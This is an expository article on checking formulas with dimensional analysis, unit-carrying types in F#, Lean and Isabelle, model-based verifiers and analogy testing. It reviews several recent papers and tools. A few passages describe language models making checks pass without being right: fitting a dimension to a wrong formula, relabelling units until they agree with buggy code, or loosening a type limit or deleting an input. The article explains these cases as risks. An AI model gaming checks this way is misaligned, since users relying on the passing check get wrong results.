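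| Formula | $\mu$ entered correctly, as (−1, 1, −1) | $\mu$ entered wrongly, as (2, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| $Re = \rho vD/\mu$ (right) | (0, 0, 0): accept | (−3, 1, 0): false rejection |
| $Re = vD/\mu$ (wrong) | (3, −1, 0): reject | (0, 0, 0): false acceptance |

For water moving at one metre per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide, the right formula gives about 100,000, which indicates turbulent flow. The wrong one gives 100 in SI units, which would indicate smooth flow.

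A model that assigns dimensions after reading the formula can easily make this mistake. A Reynolds number is dimensionless, and $v$ and $D$ are a speed and a length, so the wrong formula balances only if $\mu$ is (2, 0, −1). That is the dimension of kinematic viscosity, so the assignment looks plausible. This is the same loophole as inserting a constant with whatever dimension makes the formula balance, except that here the factor is already in the formula. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) also solves for a dimension, finding that a constant $\kappa$ must be an inverse length, but it does so in a standard equation that is not in doubt.

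Ordinary type labels, which record whether a variable holds, say, a number or text, can also pass a check without being correct. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model labels a program, and the labels are accepted once a checker reports no errors. Across 6,000 pieces of code, GPT-4o-Mini's labels exactly matched the true ones in 65% of cases. Some of the others may be harmless alternatives, but the checker can only establish that the labels are consistent with the code.

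A dimension chosen to make one equation balance is harder to keep if the symbol also appears in other equations. For example, the force needed to slide a plate of area $A$ at speed $v$ over a film of fluid of thickness $d$ and viscosity $\mu$ is $\mu Av/d$, and with the wrong dimension for $\mu$ this expression no longer has the dimension of force. Another safeguard is to take the dimensions from a source that doesn't depend on the formula.

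### Looking dimensions up

Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, built such a lookup into an agent that searches for dimensionless groups in data. A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads a description of the problem and proposes a meaning and a list of exponents for each quantity. The agent then searches a collection of 247 documented quantities, using the name of the data column, the proposed meaning and excerpts from the problem description. It leaves the proposed exponents out of the query so that they can't bias the search towards records that match them.

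The model reviews up to three records for each quantity, and the agent compares the exponents with those in the records the model cites, one component at a time. If they conflict, the agent sends the assignment back for revision, up to two times by default. The agent builds the matrix of dimensions and computes the groups only after this check.

This is better than asking a model whether its own assignment looks right, but the model still chooses which records to cite and can also justify an assignment by its own reasoning. If it mistakes one viscosity for the other, it may cite an accurate record for the wrong quantity. Cheng and colleagues tested the agent on ten physical systems, mostly described by familiar quantities such as density and pressure, so its success there is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar symbols.

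### Checking every step of a solution

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary program that first checks the arithmetic and units, and the network then scores the steps that pass.

Before solving begins, a small language model extracts the name, value and unit of each given quantity from the question. Because no formula exists yet, the list can't be adjusted to fit one. The model captures the full list in 95.2% of cases, so about one problem in twenty starts from a faulty list.

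The solving model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then writes each step as a record containing an operation, the earlier quantities it uses, and the resulting values and units. The operations come from a library of 128 calculations, such as kinetic energy or the ideal gas law, and 15 logical moves, such as substituting one equation into another. The verifier checks the format, performs the operation itself, and compares its value $x$ with the model's value $\hat{x}$. A step passes only if

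$$\frac{|x-\hat{x}|}{\max(|x|,\varepsilon)} < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-5},$$

and the units match according to Pint, a Python library that recognizes, for example, that a joule is a kg·m²/s².

The formula is too loose for very small numbers. When $|x|$ is below $10^{-5}$, it only requires the two values to differ by less than $10^{-10}$. A photon of visible light has an energy of about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, so an answer in joules that is a million times too large passes if the code follows the published formula.

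The verifier also doesn't test whether a step is appropriate for the problem. Zi and colleagues give the example of a 2-kilogram object moving at 3 metres per second, whose kinetic energy is 9 joules. A step that instead computes the object's momentum, 6 kg·m/s, passes because the arithmetic and unit are correct for momentum. Comparing the step's unit with that of the requested quantity would catch this error, but not the use of a final velocity in place of an initial one.

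Zi and colleagues trained the network to catch both, using 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong steps that pass the verifier. They made the wrong steps by having GPT-5.2 propose a different formula or a different variable with the same unit, then having a solver recompute the numbers. When the system solves a problem, it keeps eight partial solutions and samples four possible next steps for each. The verifier discards the invalid steps, and the network ranks the rest.

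| Test | Network alone | Network with verifier | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in mathematical solutions (average F1, which combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions) | 68.8 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Choosing among solutions to mathematics problems (average accuracy, %) | 47.8 | 51.5 | 49.4 |

A separate ablation added the components one at a time. The verifier raised the score on competition mathematics by 4.3 points, ordinary training of the network added 3.4, and training on the specially made wrong steps added another 3.8. Mixing the two kinds of wrong step gave an average F1 of 75.4, compared with 71.2 for swapped formulas alone and 70.9 for swapped variables alone. On 100 longer mathematics problems, a comparison system that wrote Python code produced wrong results without an error message 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the new system.

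Most of these tests are pure mathematics, which has few units to check, so the verifier's gains there must come mainly from redoing the arithmetic. On physics and chemistry questions, the verifier added 3.6 points on average, but none of the ablations turns off the unit check alone, so its share of that gain is unknown. A unit check may have few errors to catch. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the errors that models from that time made on graduate-level physics problems. Unit errors made up less than 2%, while misused concepts were the largest group.

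The verifier can also report that it cannot check a step. This happened for 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus but 38.5% in geometry. The network then has to assess the whole step by itself, including the calculation.

### Annotating code with a model

A variable in a program is usually a number with no unit attached. Libraries that attach units exist, but *SA4U* (2022) reports that popular open-source drone firmware didn't use them, and that their major drawback is the need to label every variable. Language models can now do much of this labelling.

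The security company Trail of Bits released a tool for this purpose in *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026), mainly for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The units are therefore tokens, shares and prices, and the labels also record how many decimal places a number has. Two kinds of token get different units, so adding them is an error. A check based on the metric system would miss this error because both amounts are plain numbers.

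The plugin works in four phases. One model agent defines a vocabulary of units, and others label the variables and the more complex arithmetic. The plugin then propagates the labels between functions and files, and finally looks for mismatches and ranks them by severity. Trail of Bits' instructions for the plugin assign this last phase to another model agent, although the company describes the plugin as flagging mismatches mechanically. The agent follows written rules but, unlike a program that compares exponents, can misapply them.

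Trail of Bits tested the plugin on dimensional errors from several unpublished audits, with ten runs per codebase. The plugin found an average of 93% of the errors (standard deviation 12 percentage points), compared with 50% (standard deviation 20) for a baseline prompt. The improvement is large enough to be interesting, but a tool that flagged every line would find every error, and the announcement doesn't give the false-alarm rate. A developer therefore can't tell how many false reports to expect for each real bug. The announcement also omits the number of errors tested, and the test can't count errors that the original auditors missed.

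Trail of Bits acknowledges that a mismatch during propagation may come from a poor guess about a function's units, and this phase tries to repair such labels. As with fitting $\mu$ to the Reynolds number, changing a label until it agrees with the code can remove the only sign of a bug. To limit this risk, the instructions tell the agents to flag uncertain guesses and reject a list of excuses. One such excuse is that a formula follows the same pattern as another protocol, which is inadequate because the quantities may have different dimensions there.

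### Why dimensions narrow a search for formulas but don't settle it

Programs that search for formulas show more directly how much dimensions help. Symbolic regression is the search for an equation that fits a set of data. Its standard test uses about 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and the program has to recover each equation from data, sometimes with units.

The Buckingham Pi theorem narrows the formula down, as it did for the pendulum, but leaves a function of the dimensionless groups open. Suppose a particle's energy depends on its mass $m$, its speed $v$ and the speed of light $c$. Then

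$$E = mc^2 f(v/c).$$

In the equation $E = mc^2 f(v/c)$, $f(x) = 1/\sqrt{1-x^2}$ gives the total energy in relativity, and $f(x) = x^2/2$ gives Newton's kinetic energy. Such an $f$ reduces to a constant only when the inputs form no dimensionless group. Bruneton (2025) found in *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* that units determine the form of only 26 of 117 Feynman equations.

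Ruling out formulas early can still save a lot of computation. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, treat the unknown dimensions in a partly built formula as a system of linear equations. If the system has no solution, their program drops the formula before fitting it to data. The program recovered all 120 equations from noise-free data and about half with 10% noise, though units were only one part of the method.

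A unit check can bring little benefit when a language model proposes the formulas. Song, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, found that adding one lowered recovery slightly, from 82.5% to 81.7% without noise and from 71.7% to 69.2% at the highest noise level. They suggest that the model's proposals already reflect most of the dimensional information. The check still made some searches faster. At the highest noise level, the upper quartile of the number of rounds needed fell from 10 to 3.5.

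In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce formulas from data, with and without descriptions of the variables and their dimensions. With these descriptions, the numerical fit was slightly worse ($R^2$ fell from 0.768 to 0.758), while what they call symbolic recovery rose from 0.430 to 0.438. They define symbolic recovery as the share of formulas whose worst error stays within a tolerance, so it doesn't directly test whether a formula is right. Both values are consistent with a test set of 256 formulas, which would make the gain two formulas. The training formulas were random expressions with randomly chosen physical quantities that happened to have consistent dimensions. A model can learn the rules of dimensions from these, but not which laws hold in nature.

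Choosing among the remaining formulas requires data. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a conducting fluid flows through a duct in a magnetic field, and the six input quantities form two independent dimensionless groups. The theorem doesn't rank them or their combinations. Using 483 simulated cases, the agent found that one combination of duct width, density, viscosity and pressure gradient was enough to predict the speed, and that the magnetic field had little effect over the range simulated.

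Dimensional checks and data together sometimes cannot single out one formula. Ibata and colleagues looked for the law relating the acceleration of matter in galaxies to the acceleration expected from the visible gas and stars. Five formulas, all of which can be written with consistent dimensions, predicted galaxies outside the fitted set almost equally well. Their errors ranged from 0.106 to 0.116 on a logarithmic scale, with an uncertainty of 0.022, so Ibata and colleagues reported a family of possible laws instead of choosing one.

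## Languages whose types carry units and assumptions

The tools described so far attach dimensions to existing formulas and code. Some programming languages instead include units in a program's types, so that code with inconsistent units doesn't run. Types can also record some of the assumptions behind a formula, which a list of exponents can't do.

### Type checking

An expression's type determines what a program may do with it. In most languages, `7` is a number and `"seven"` is text. Multiplying two numbers gives a number, but there is no rule for the type of a number multiplied by text.

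A type checker applies such rules to every expression in a program before the program runs. It works up from the smallest parts, much as a dimensional check does with a formula. It compares every function call with the function's declared input and result types. The checker examines the code rather than the data, so its result applies to every input the program could receive, not just those someone has tested.

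A length and a mass usually have the same type, "floating-point number", so confusing them is not a type error. Microsoft's language F# lets the type include a unit:

```
let distanceTravelled (speed: float<m/s>, time: float<s>) : float<m> =
    speed * time
```

A call that passes 3 kilograms as the time doesn't compile. The function also fails to compile if someone writes `speed / time`, because the result is in m/s² and the declared return type is metres.

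Types that carry units are stricter than a dimensional check. *Text2Model* (2025), which has language models write simulations of chemical reactors, gives the example of an equation mixing joules and calories. Both are units of energy, so the dimensions agree, but the result is wrong by a factor of about 4.2. A language with separate types for the two units rejects the sum until someone converts one of them.

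### How F# infers units

Programmers don't have to label every expression. F#'s *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the language's specification, gives two short functions, one that squares a number and one that adds two squares:

```
let sqr (x: float<_>) = x * x
let sumOfSquares x y = sqr x + sqr y
```

The underscore leaves the unit open. In the second function, the compiler gives $x$ the unit $u$ and $y$ the unit $v$, so the squares have units $u^2$ and $v^2$. Addition requires $u^2 = v^2$, hence $u = v$, and the compiler infers that the function takes two numbers in the same unit, which can be any unit, and returns a number in that unit squared. Each such condition is a set of linear equations for the exponents. From $u^2 = \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2$ the compiler gets $u = \text{m}/\text{s}$, while $\text{m}^2 = \text{s}$ has no solution and produces an error.

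Andrew Kennedy developed the theory of types that carry units in the 1990s. In *Dimension Types* (1994), he showed that every expression with a valid type in his system has a most general type, and gave an algorithm that finds it. F# adopted the idea in 2008, according to Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*. The compiler erases the units after checking them, so they don't slow the program down.

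Unit inference can also hide a mistake. If a programmer writes the wrong formula for the falling stone, $v^2 = u^2 + 2gt$, and leaves the units of all three inputs open, the compiler accepts it and gives $g$ whatever unit allows $2gt$ to be added to $u^2$. The error appears only when someone calls the function with a speed, an acceleration and a time, or declares their units in advance.

### The rescaling theorem

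A function like `sqr` is generic in its units: it works for metres, kilograms or anything else. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that the behaviour of such a function can't depend on how large the units are. If $f$ takes a number in any unit $u$ and returns one in $u^n$, then for every positive $k$

$$f(kx) = k^n f(x).$$

Changing kilograms to pounds multiplies the input of `sqr` by about 2.2 and its output by about 2.2². The proof shows that the basic arithmetic operations scale correctly when units change, and that every way of combining them in a program preserves this property. The type alone therefore guarantees how the output scales.

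Setting $x = 1$ gives $f(k) = k^n f(1)$, so for positive inputs the type determines the function up to the constant $f(1)$. The Buckingham Pi theorem extracts the same information from dimensions. Neither method determines the constant, since $x^2$ and $5x^2$ have the same type. Kennedy also proved a version for several inputs. For example, a generic function that computes the square of a pendulum's period from its mass, length, gravity and angle is equivalent, for positive values, to a function of one pure number.

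For some types, no useful function can be written with arithmetic and comparisons alone. A generic square root, for example, would take a number in $u^2$ and return one in $u$. Multiplying and dividing numbers in $u^2$ gives only even powers of $u$, and adding or subtracting doesn't change the unit. Getting $u$ would require a whole number $z$ with $2z = 1$, and none exists. The one exception is zero, which the language allows in any unit. Kennedy proved that any function of this type written with the four arithmetic operations and comparisons, even one with loops, either returns zero or never finishes.

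The problem goes away if the program is given a starting guess $y$ in $u$ as well as the number $a$ in $u^2$. It can then repeatedly replace $y$ by $\tfrac12(y + a/y)$, and every term has the right unit. F# needs no guess because the square root is built into the language. The result can also reveal missing inputs. Bridgman could not get an orbital period from two masses and a distance, and no generic function can compute one from those inputs either.

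### When a program converts units

Kennedy's theorem covers a language without unit conversions. A program that converts metres to feet has to multiply by 3.28, and that factor is wrong if the metre changes and the foot doesn't. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) shows that a generic program with conversions still behaves the same if all units of one dimension change by the same factor, but not in general if they change by different factors. All of the paper's proofs are checked in Lean.

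Allen also gives a procedure for checking whether a wrong conversion factor could affect a program's answer. Converting metres to feet and back multiplies by a factor and then by its inverse, so an error in the factor cancels, but a one-way conversion passes the error on. The procedure certifies that the answer is safe, identifies the factor through which an error would enter, or gives no verdict.

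Conversion factors can contradict each other. Suppose a file declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and, because of a typing error, a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting a yard to metres directly gives 0.9, but converting through feet gives 0.9144. Allen's checker rejects such a set of declarations. It would accept the first two alone even if the foot were mistyped as 0.3084 metres, because they would still be consistent.

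### Physical quantities in Isabelle and Lean

Proof assistants can use the same kind of types in theorems. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023) describes a library of about 2,500 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. A quantity's type specifies a kind of number, a dimension and a system of units, so a metric length has type $\mathbb{R}[L, SI]$. Equating 20 metres with 30 pounds is a type error, and so is adding a metric length to an imperial one without a conversion.

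Isabelle's types can't contain a list of exponents, so the library builds dimensions out of special types with operations for products and inverses. This makes $L \cdot T^{-1} \cdot T$ and $L$ different types, even though they are the same dimension. A function compares the exponents and changes the type if they agree; otherwise, it returns zero in the requested dimension. Returning zero can't make the logic inconsistent, but someone who mistakenly used the function to convert a speed to a length would get 0 metres and no error message. An additional step works out the right target type, so users don't have to supply it.

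Lean's types can contain values, which makes the Lean library of Bobbin and colleagues more direct. It defines a dimension as a map from base dimensions to exponents:

```
def dimension (B) (E) := B → E
```

Here `B` is the set of base dimensions and `E` is the kind of number used for exponents. Velocity is the map that sends length to 1, time to −1 and every other base dimension to 0. `B` is not fixed, and the library includes a base dimension for currency. A physical variable carries its dimension in its type, and addition is defined only for two variables of the same dimension.

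$F = ma$ also needs a conversion in Lean, which doesn't immediately treat the dimension of force as equal to that of mass times acceleration. But this conversion requires a proof that the dimensions are equal, and the definition doesn't compile without it. A small program searches for the proof, and it succeeded in every case Bobbin and colleagues tried.

Their definition of the Lennard-Jones potential takes an energy $\varepsilon$ and two lengths, $\sigma$ and $r$, and returns an energy. It needs two conversions, one to subtract $(\sigma/r)^6$ from $(\sigma/r)^{12}$ and one to treat an energy times a pure number as an energy. Anyone who uses the theorem about its derivative must also prove that $r$ is not zero. This condition still allows a negative $r$, although the distance between two molecules can't be negative.

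Both libraries assume that their own declarations are correct, and each paper contains one that is wrong. The metric system fixes the light output of a certain green source at 683 lumens per watt. A watt is a kg·m²/s³, so dividing by it puts s³ in the numerator. The Lean definition puts s³ in the denominator in both the type and the value, so the two match and Lean reports no error. Foster and Wolff convert one imperial ounce to about 37.8 grams, which is a twelfth of a pound, but an ounce is a sixteenth of a pound, or about 28.3 grams.

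Proving known equations between units is a good way to find such mistakes. For example, Foster and Wolff prove that a farad is a coulomb per volt, and the proof would fail if any exponent in the three definitions were wrong. Trying to prove an equation between ounces and pounds would have exposed the wrong factor.

### Kinds, reference frames and differences

Unit errors are a small share of the mistakes language models make when writing physics. In tests by Wang and colleagues, misused concepts and models accounted for 67% of GPT-4o's errors, 56% of DeepSeek-V3's and 52% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These language models are old, but the proportions suggest that types would be more useful if they recorded more than units.

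A type can also carry the kind of quantity. Torque and work have the same dimension, so a dimensional check accepts $W = \tau$ even though the angle is missing. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (McKeever, 2022) gives each value a name as well as a unit. Two named quantities can be added only if their names match, and assigning a torque to a variable for work fails. The sum of a named and an unnamed quantity keeps the name. Otherwise, someone could add an unnamed quantity to a work value and then add a torque to the result.

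Multiplication is harder, because a force times a distance could be either torque or work. McKeever's rules don't assign a kind of quantity to any product, and the programmer puts the multiplication inside a function that declares the kind it returns. The checker accepts that declaration without verifying it, so a function declared to return work can contain the incorrect $W = 2\tau\theta$ as well as the correct $W = \tau\theta$.

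Types can also carry a reference frame, which specifies what a measurement is relative to. In *Dimensional Analysis Made Easy*, Taylor (2024) treats the type of an altitude as a pair consisting of a dimension and a frame, such as "above the launch site". Taylor describes an error in which drone software passes a velocity measured along forward, right and down axes to a function written for north, east and down axes. Both velocities are in metres per second. If the forward axis points east, the software treats an eastward flight as a northward one.

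The same confusion can make a scientific formula give the wrong answer. In Sonin's $p = ae^{-bz}$, $a$ is the air pressure at the ground and $z$ is the height above the ground. Suppose a weather station 1,500 metres above sea level measures 845 hectopascals, and someone wants the pressure 500 metres above the station. With $z$ as 500 metres, the formula gives about 796 hectopascals. If they mistakenly use the height above sea level, 2,000 metres, it gives 665, even though the units are still correct.

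Types for temperature should distinguish a point on a scale from a difference between two points. Foster and Wolff define $T$ °C as $T + 273.15$ kelvins, which is right for a thermometer reading. But warming something by 10 °C means warming it by 10 kelvins, not 283.15. Confusing the two would raise the calculated heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by 10 °C from 42 kilojoules to about 1,190. A language can use separate types for temperatures and temperature differences. Subtracting one temperature from another then gives a difference, adding a difference to a temperature gives a temperature, and adding two temperatures is an error.

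### Stating where a formula is valid

Types can also restrict values, for example to positive masses or to angles up to a maximum. In the following pseudocode, the type `SmallAngle` contains only angles up to 0.2 radians, where the textbook formula for the pendulum is accurate to about a quarter of a percent.

```
type SmallAngle = number x where 0 <= x <= 0.2      // radians

function period(length: metres, release: SmallAngle) -> seconds
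    return 2 * pi * sqrt(length / (9.81 m/s^2))

period(1 m, 0.1)      // accepted: 2.0 seconds
period(1 m, 1.57)     // rejected: 1.57 is greater than 0.2
```

The second call is for a pendulum released from the horizontal, whose real period is about 18% longer than the formula gives. A dimensional check accepts the call because an angle is a pure number and the result is a time. The textbook formula contains no angle, so the calculation doesn't use `release`, and a function of the length alone would leave nowhere to state the assumption. The extra input makes the caller state the angle before getting a period.

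If the angle comes from a sensor, its value isn't available when the checker runs, so the program has to test the angle before using it and handle angles over the limit separately. Someone also has to choose the limit of 0.2. If the declaration allowed angles up to 2, the checker would accept the horizontal release, because it only compares numbers with the stated range and has no information about how pendulums swing.

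### Unit errors and the cost of preventing them

Unit errors occur in working software. Allen cites a 2017 study in which an automatic detector found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Another checker found a line in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^6$, which makes the result $10^{12}$ times too small. The overall frequency of such errors is hard to establish. In *Quantity Checking through Unit of Measurement Libraries, Current Status and Future Directions*, McKeever, Paçaci and Bennich-Björkman suspect that many go unreported because only dramatic failures make the news, but they call their evidence anecdotal.

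Many unit libraries exist, so a shortage of tools doesn't explain the lack of adoption. *Lack of Adoption of Units of Measurement Libraries* counts about 3,700 working unit libraries on the web, and *The Next 700 Unit Checkers* singles out 82 as well developed, 38 of which had been updated in the previous two years. These counts don't measure what share of scientific programs use one. In interviews that McKeever cites, users complained that the libraries worked poorly with other software, cluttered the code, slowed programs down and required costly rewrites.

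Labelling variables is a large part of the work. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* reports that scientific Fortran code has about one variable declaration for every ten lines, so a program of 100,000 lines has about 10,000 variables. Inference reduces this work considerably. Taylor reports that one tool, which infers units and frames and proposes repairs, processed 849,000 lines of drone code in 37 minutes.

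Richer types also make derivations longer. Botta and Jansson (2026), in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, write that after ten years of advocacy they had hardly convinced any climate modeller that functional programming languages, some of them with very expressive types, were useful. They show why with a simple ocean model, in which water at temperature $T$ approaches the temperature $T_e$ of its surroundings:

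$$\frac{dT}{dt} = c\,(T_e - T).$$

Substituting $y = T/T_e$ and $\tau = ct$ gives $dy/d\tau = 1 - y$. The derivation takes four short lines on paper and nine with explicit types for every function, and those types don't yet include dimensions.

### Ways around the types

A program can remove a unit from a value by dividing by it. In F#, dividing a length by `1.0<m>` gives a plain number, and multiplying that number by `1.0<kg>` gives a mass. The type rules allow both steps. Together, the two constants are equivalent to a factor of one kilogram per metre, which is the inserted constant $\kappa$ from dimensional analysis in another form. Banning these steps is impractical because legitimate programs use them to pass numbers to libraries without units, but a reviewer can at least search the code for them.

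Units also disappear when data leave a program. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds that the specification required. One pound-second is about 4.4 newton-seconds. If the file passed from that software to the next program contained only numbers, types inside either program could not have caught the error. The program that reads such a file has to assign a unit to each number, and the type checker cannot verify that unit unless the file also includes it.

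Language models make labelling less work, but a model that writes both the types and the code can make them agree by changing either one. If the compiler rejects the pendulum released from the horizontal, a model can shorten the swing, use a better formula, raise the limit in `SmallAngle` to 2, or delete the extra input. All four changes remove the error, but only the better formula gives the right period for that pendulum. The types are a much better safeguard if a person first writes the function's declaration, its range and the unit definitions, and the model may change only the code inside the function.

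## Testing an analogy between two fields

Units and types check formulas within one field. A cross-domain analogy also depends on two fields corresponding, and they may not correspond even if every formula is correct in its original field. For example, the factorization formula that Claude copied in Schwartz's project was correct for its original system.

Validly transferring a result from one field (the source) to another (the target) requires a dictionary that pairs each source quantity with a target quantity. The dictionary must map dimensions consistently and turn the source's equations into the target's. The assumptions behind the result must also hold in the target. A program can compare dimensions, substitute symbols and check whether the two sets of equations match, but checking the assumptions requires measurements or knowledge of the target.

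### A spring and a circuit

The first equation below describes a block of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, slowed by a damper of strength $c$. The second describes a coil, a resistor and a capacitor connected in a single loop.

$$m\ddot x + c\dot x + kx = 0, \qquad L\ddot q + R\dot q + \frac{q}{C} = 0.$$

Here $x$ is the block's displacement, $q$ the charge on the capacitor, $L$ the coil's inductance, $R$ the resistance and $C$ the capacitance. Dots denote time derivatives.

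| Spring | Circuit | Spring unit divided by circuit unit |
|---|---|---|
| displacement $x$ (metre) | charge $q$ (coulomb) | metre/coulomb |
| mass $m$ (kilogram) | inductance $L$ (henry) | coulomb²/metre² |
| damping $c$ (kilogram/second) | resistance $R$ (ohm) | coulomb²/metre² |
| stiffness $k$ (newton/metre) | inverse capacitance $1/C$ (1/farad) | coulomb²/metre² |

Paired quantities can have different dimensions, as mass and inductance do, but the conversions between them must be consistent. Mass, damping coefficient and spring constant all change dimension by the same factor when they are replaced by inductance, resistance and inverse capacitance, so terms that can be added in the mechanical equation can still be added in the electrical one. In $\tfrac12 kx^2$, that factor cancels with the one from replacing displacement with charge, so the energy stored in the spring corresponds to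 the energy in the capacitor, $q^2/2C$.

A consistent dictionary also turns every dimensionless group into another dimensionless group. The group that matters here is the damping ratio, which determines how quickly the oscillation dies away:

$$\zeta = \frac{c}{2\sqrt{km}} \quad\longleftrightarrow\quad \zeta = \frac{R}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{L}}.$$

For $m = 2$ kg, $k = 8$ N/m and $c = 1.6$ kg/s, the ratio is $1.6/(2\sqrt{16}) = 0.2$. For $L = 0.5$ H, $C = 0.02$ F and $R = 2\ \Omega$, it is $1 \times \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. After release from rest, each swing in either system therefore reaches about 28% of the previous one on the same side. Each swing takes 3.2 seconds in the spring and 0.64 seconds in the circuit, so someone could predict the spring's motion by multiplying the times measured in the circuit by five.

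Under similarity by dimensionless groups, two systems behave alike once their quantities are rescaled if their equations have the same form and their dimensionless groups are equal. Engineers can use similar correspondences to predict stresses in a planned structure from the flow of water through pipes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*.

Suppose a text compares a damped spring to a series RLC circuit but pairs stiffness $k$ with capacitance $C$ instead of $1/C$. Then $m/k$, a time squared, becomes $L/C$, a resistance squared. The damping ratio should be dimensionless, but it becomes $R/(2\sqrt{LC})$, which has units of ohms per second, so the pairing fails the unit check.

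A nonlinear resistor breaks the analogy without failing this check. A lamp filament, for example, resists more as the current heats it. Suppose the voltage across the resistor is $Ri(1 + i^2/i_0^2)$, where $i$ is the current and $i_0$ is one ampere. The bracket is a pure number, so no dimension changes, but at one ampere the voltage is 4 volts instead of 2. Large oscillations lose a greater share of their size per swing than small ones, while the spring's oscillations always lose the same share. A program that has the resistor's true equation can find the extra term. If the text gives only "resistance $R$", someone has to measure the resistor at several currents.

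The damping ratio also depends on how the components are wired. If the original three components are connected side by side instead of in one loop, the ratio is $\sqrt{L/C}/(2R) = 1.25$, and a system with a ratio above 1 doesn't oscillate. The formula for the loop would give 0.2, which has the right units but wrongly predicts an oscillation.

### A rumour that spreads like dye

The equation for dye spreading along a tube of still water is

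$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where $u$ is the amount of dye per unit length and $D$ measures how fast it spreads. Someone might apply this to a rumour spreading along a road, with $u$ as the number of people per kilometre who have heard it. A dimensional check can never object, because $u$ appears exactly once in each term and its dimension cancels. The check only requires $D$ to be an area per unit of time, whatever is spreading.

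The derivation makes two assumptions that need checking. The first is that dye is conserved, so the amount in a stretch of tube changes only when dye crosses its ends. The second is that spreading is local, so the flow at a point depends only on how steeply the concentration changes there.

Rumours aren't conserved, because the person who passes one on still knows it. Under the diffusion equation, a rumour that starts with ten people is known to exactly ten people forever. A better equation adds a term for telling others:

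$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + ru\left(1 - \frac{u}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the rate at which people pass the rumour on and $K$ is the number of people per kilometre. This passes the dimensional check too, but it predicts something very different. With $D = 1$ km² per day and $r = 1$ per day, the rumour advances at about $2\sqrt{rD} = 2$ km per day and covers 200 km in 100 days. Diffusion alone would typically carry it $\sqrt{2Dt} \approx 14$ km.

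Both equations still assume that the rumour spreads locally, but one phone call can start it in a distant town. Records of who heard the rumour, where and when would test this assumption and the assumption that the rumour is conserved. If it isn't conserved, the total number of people who have heard it would keep growing. New clusters far from the old ones would show that it doesn't spread locally.

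### When similarity counts as evidence

In 1963, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal analogies from material ones. A formal analogy matches the properties and relations of two systems that may have nothing else in common. *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) gives the example of applying ideas from quantum mechanics to financial transactions. A material analogy rests on similarities in what the systems are like, as when researchers predict a drug's effect on people from its effect on mice.

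Hesse thought that only material analogies support predictions, and only under three conditions. People must be able to recognize the similarities without relying on the theory in question, the similarities must be causally relevant to the prediction, and no known difference can undermine the prediction. The analogy between a spreading rumour and spreading dye fails the last two conditions. Both start in one place and spread outwards, but the dye's slow spread depends on the total amount of dye being conserved, and rumours aren't conserved.

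Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy, gives a related account. An analogy needs a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature being carried over. It also needs reason to think that the same connection could exist in the target, with no critical difference between source and target.

Applying either account takes judgment about which similarities and differences matter, so neither is a mechanical check. John Norton goes further and says philosophers should stop looking for a universal schema, because each analogical inference is justified by a particular fact about the systems involved (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). If Norton is right, no program can validate an analogy from its form alone.

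### The dispute over analogue black holes

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should emit faint thermal radiation. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) points out that for a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the radiation's temperature would be roughly a hundred million times lower than that of the cosmic microwave background, so detecting it directly is practically impossible.

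In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying Hawking radiation in a fluid instead of a black hole. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound cannot travel upstream, much as light cannot leave a black hole. The equation for sound in such a flow can be written in the same form as the equation for a field near a black hole, and Hawking's calculation then predicts radiation made of sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this radiation in a cloud of ultracold atoms.

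*Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2014) argues that analogue experiments could confirm Hawking radiation in real black holes. The argument relies on the matching equations and on theoretical calculations suggesting that, under certain conditions, the effect doesn't depend on the small-scale structure of the medium. Finding the effect in several different media would support this.

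Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument begs the question by assuming that Hawking's model describes black holes, which observing the radiation was supposed to help establish. In their view, the experiments can only support the claim that anything the model describes will radiate. They add that one of the main calculations assumes a violation of relativity at extremely small scales, which other experiments make unlikely.

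Some made-up probabilities show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose someone is 50% confident that small-scale structure doesn't matter, and gives Hawking radiation an 80% chance if it doesn't and a 30% chance if it does, which makes their overall confidence in the radiation 55%. If the same assumption covers both fluids and black holes, successful fluid experiments can raise the 55% towards 80%, but not above it. If black holes need a separate assumption, the experiments leave it at 55%.

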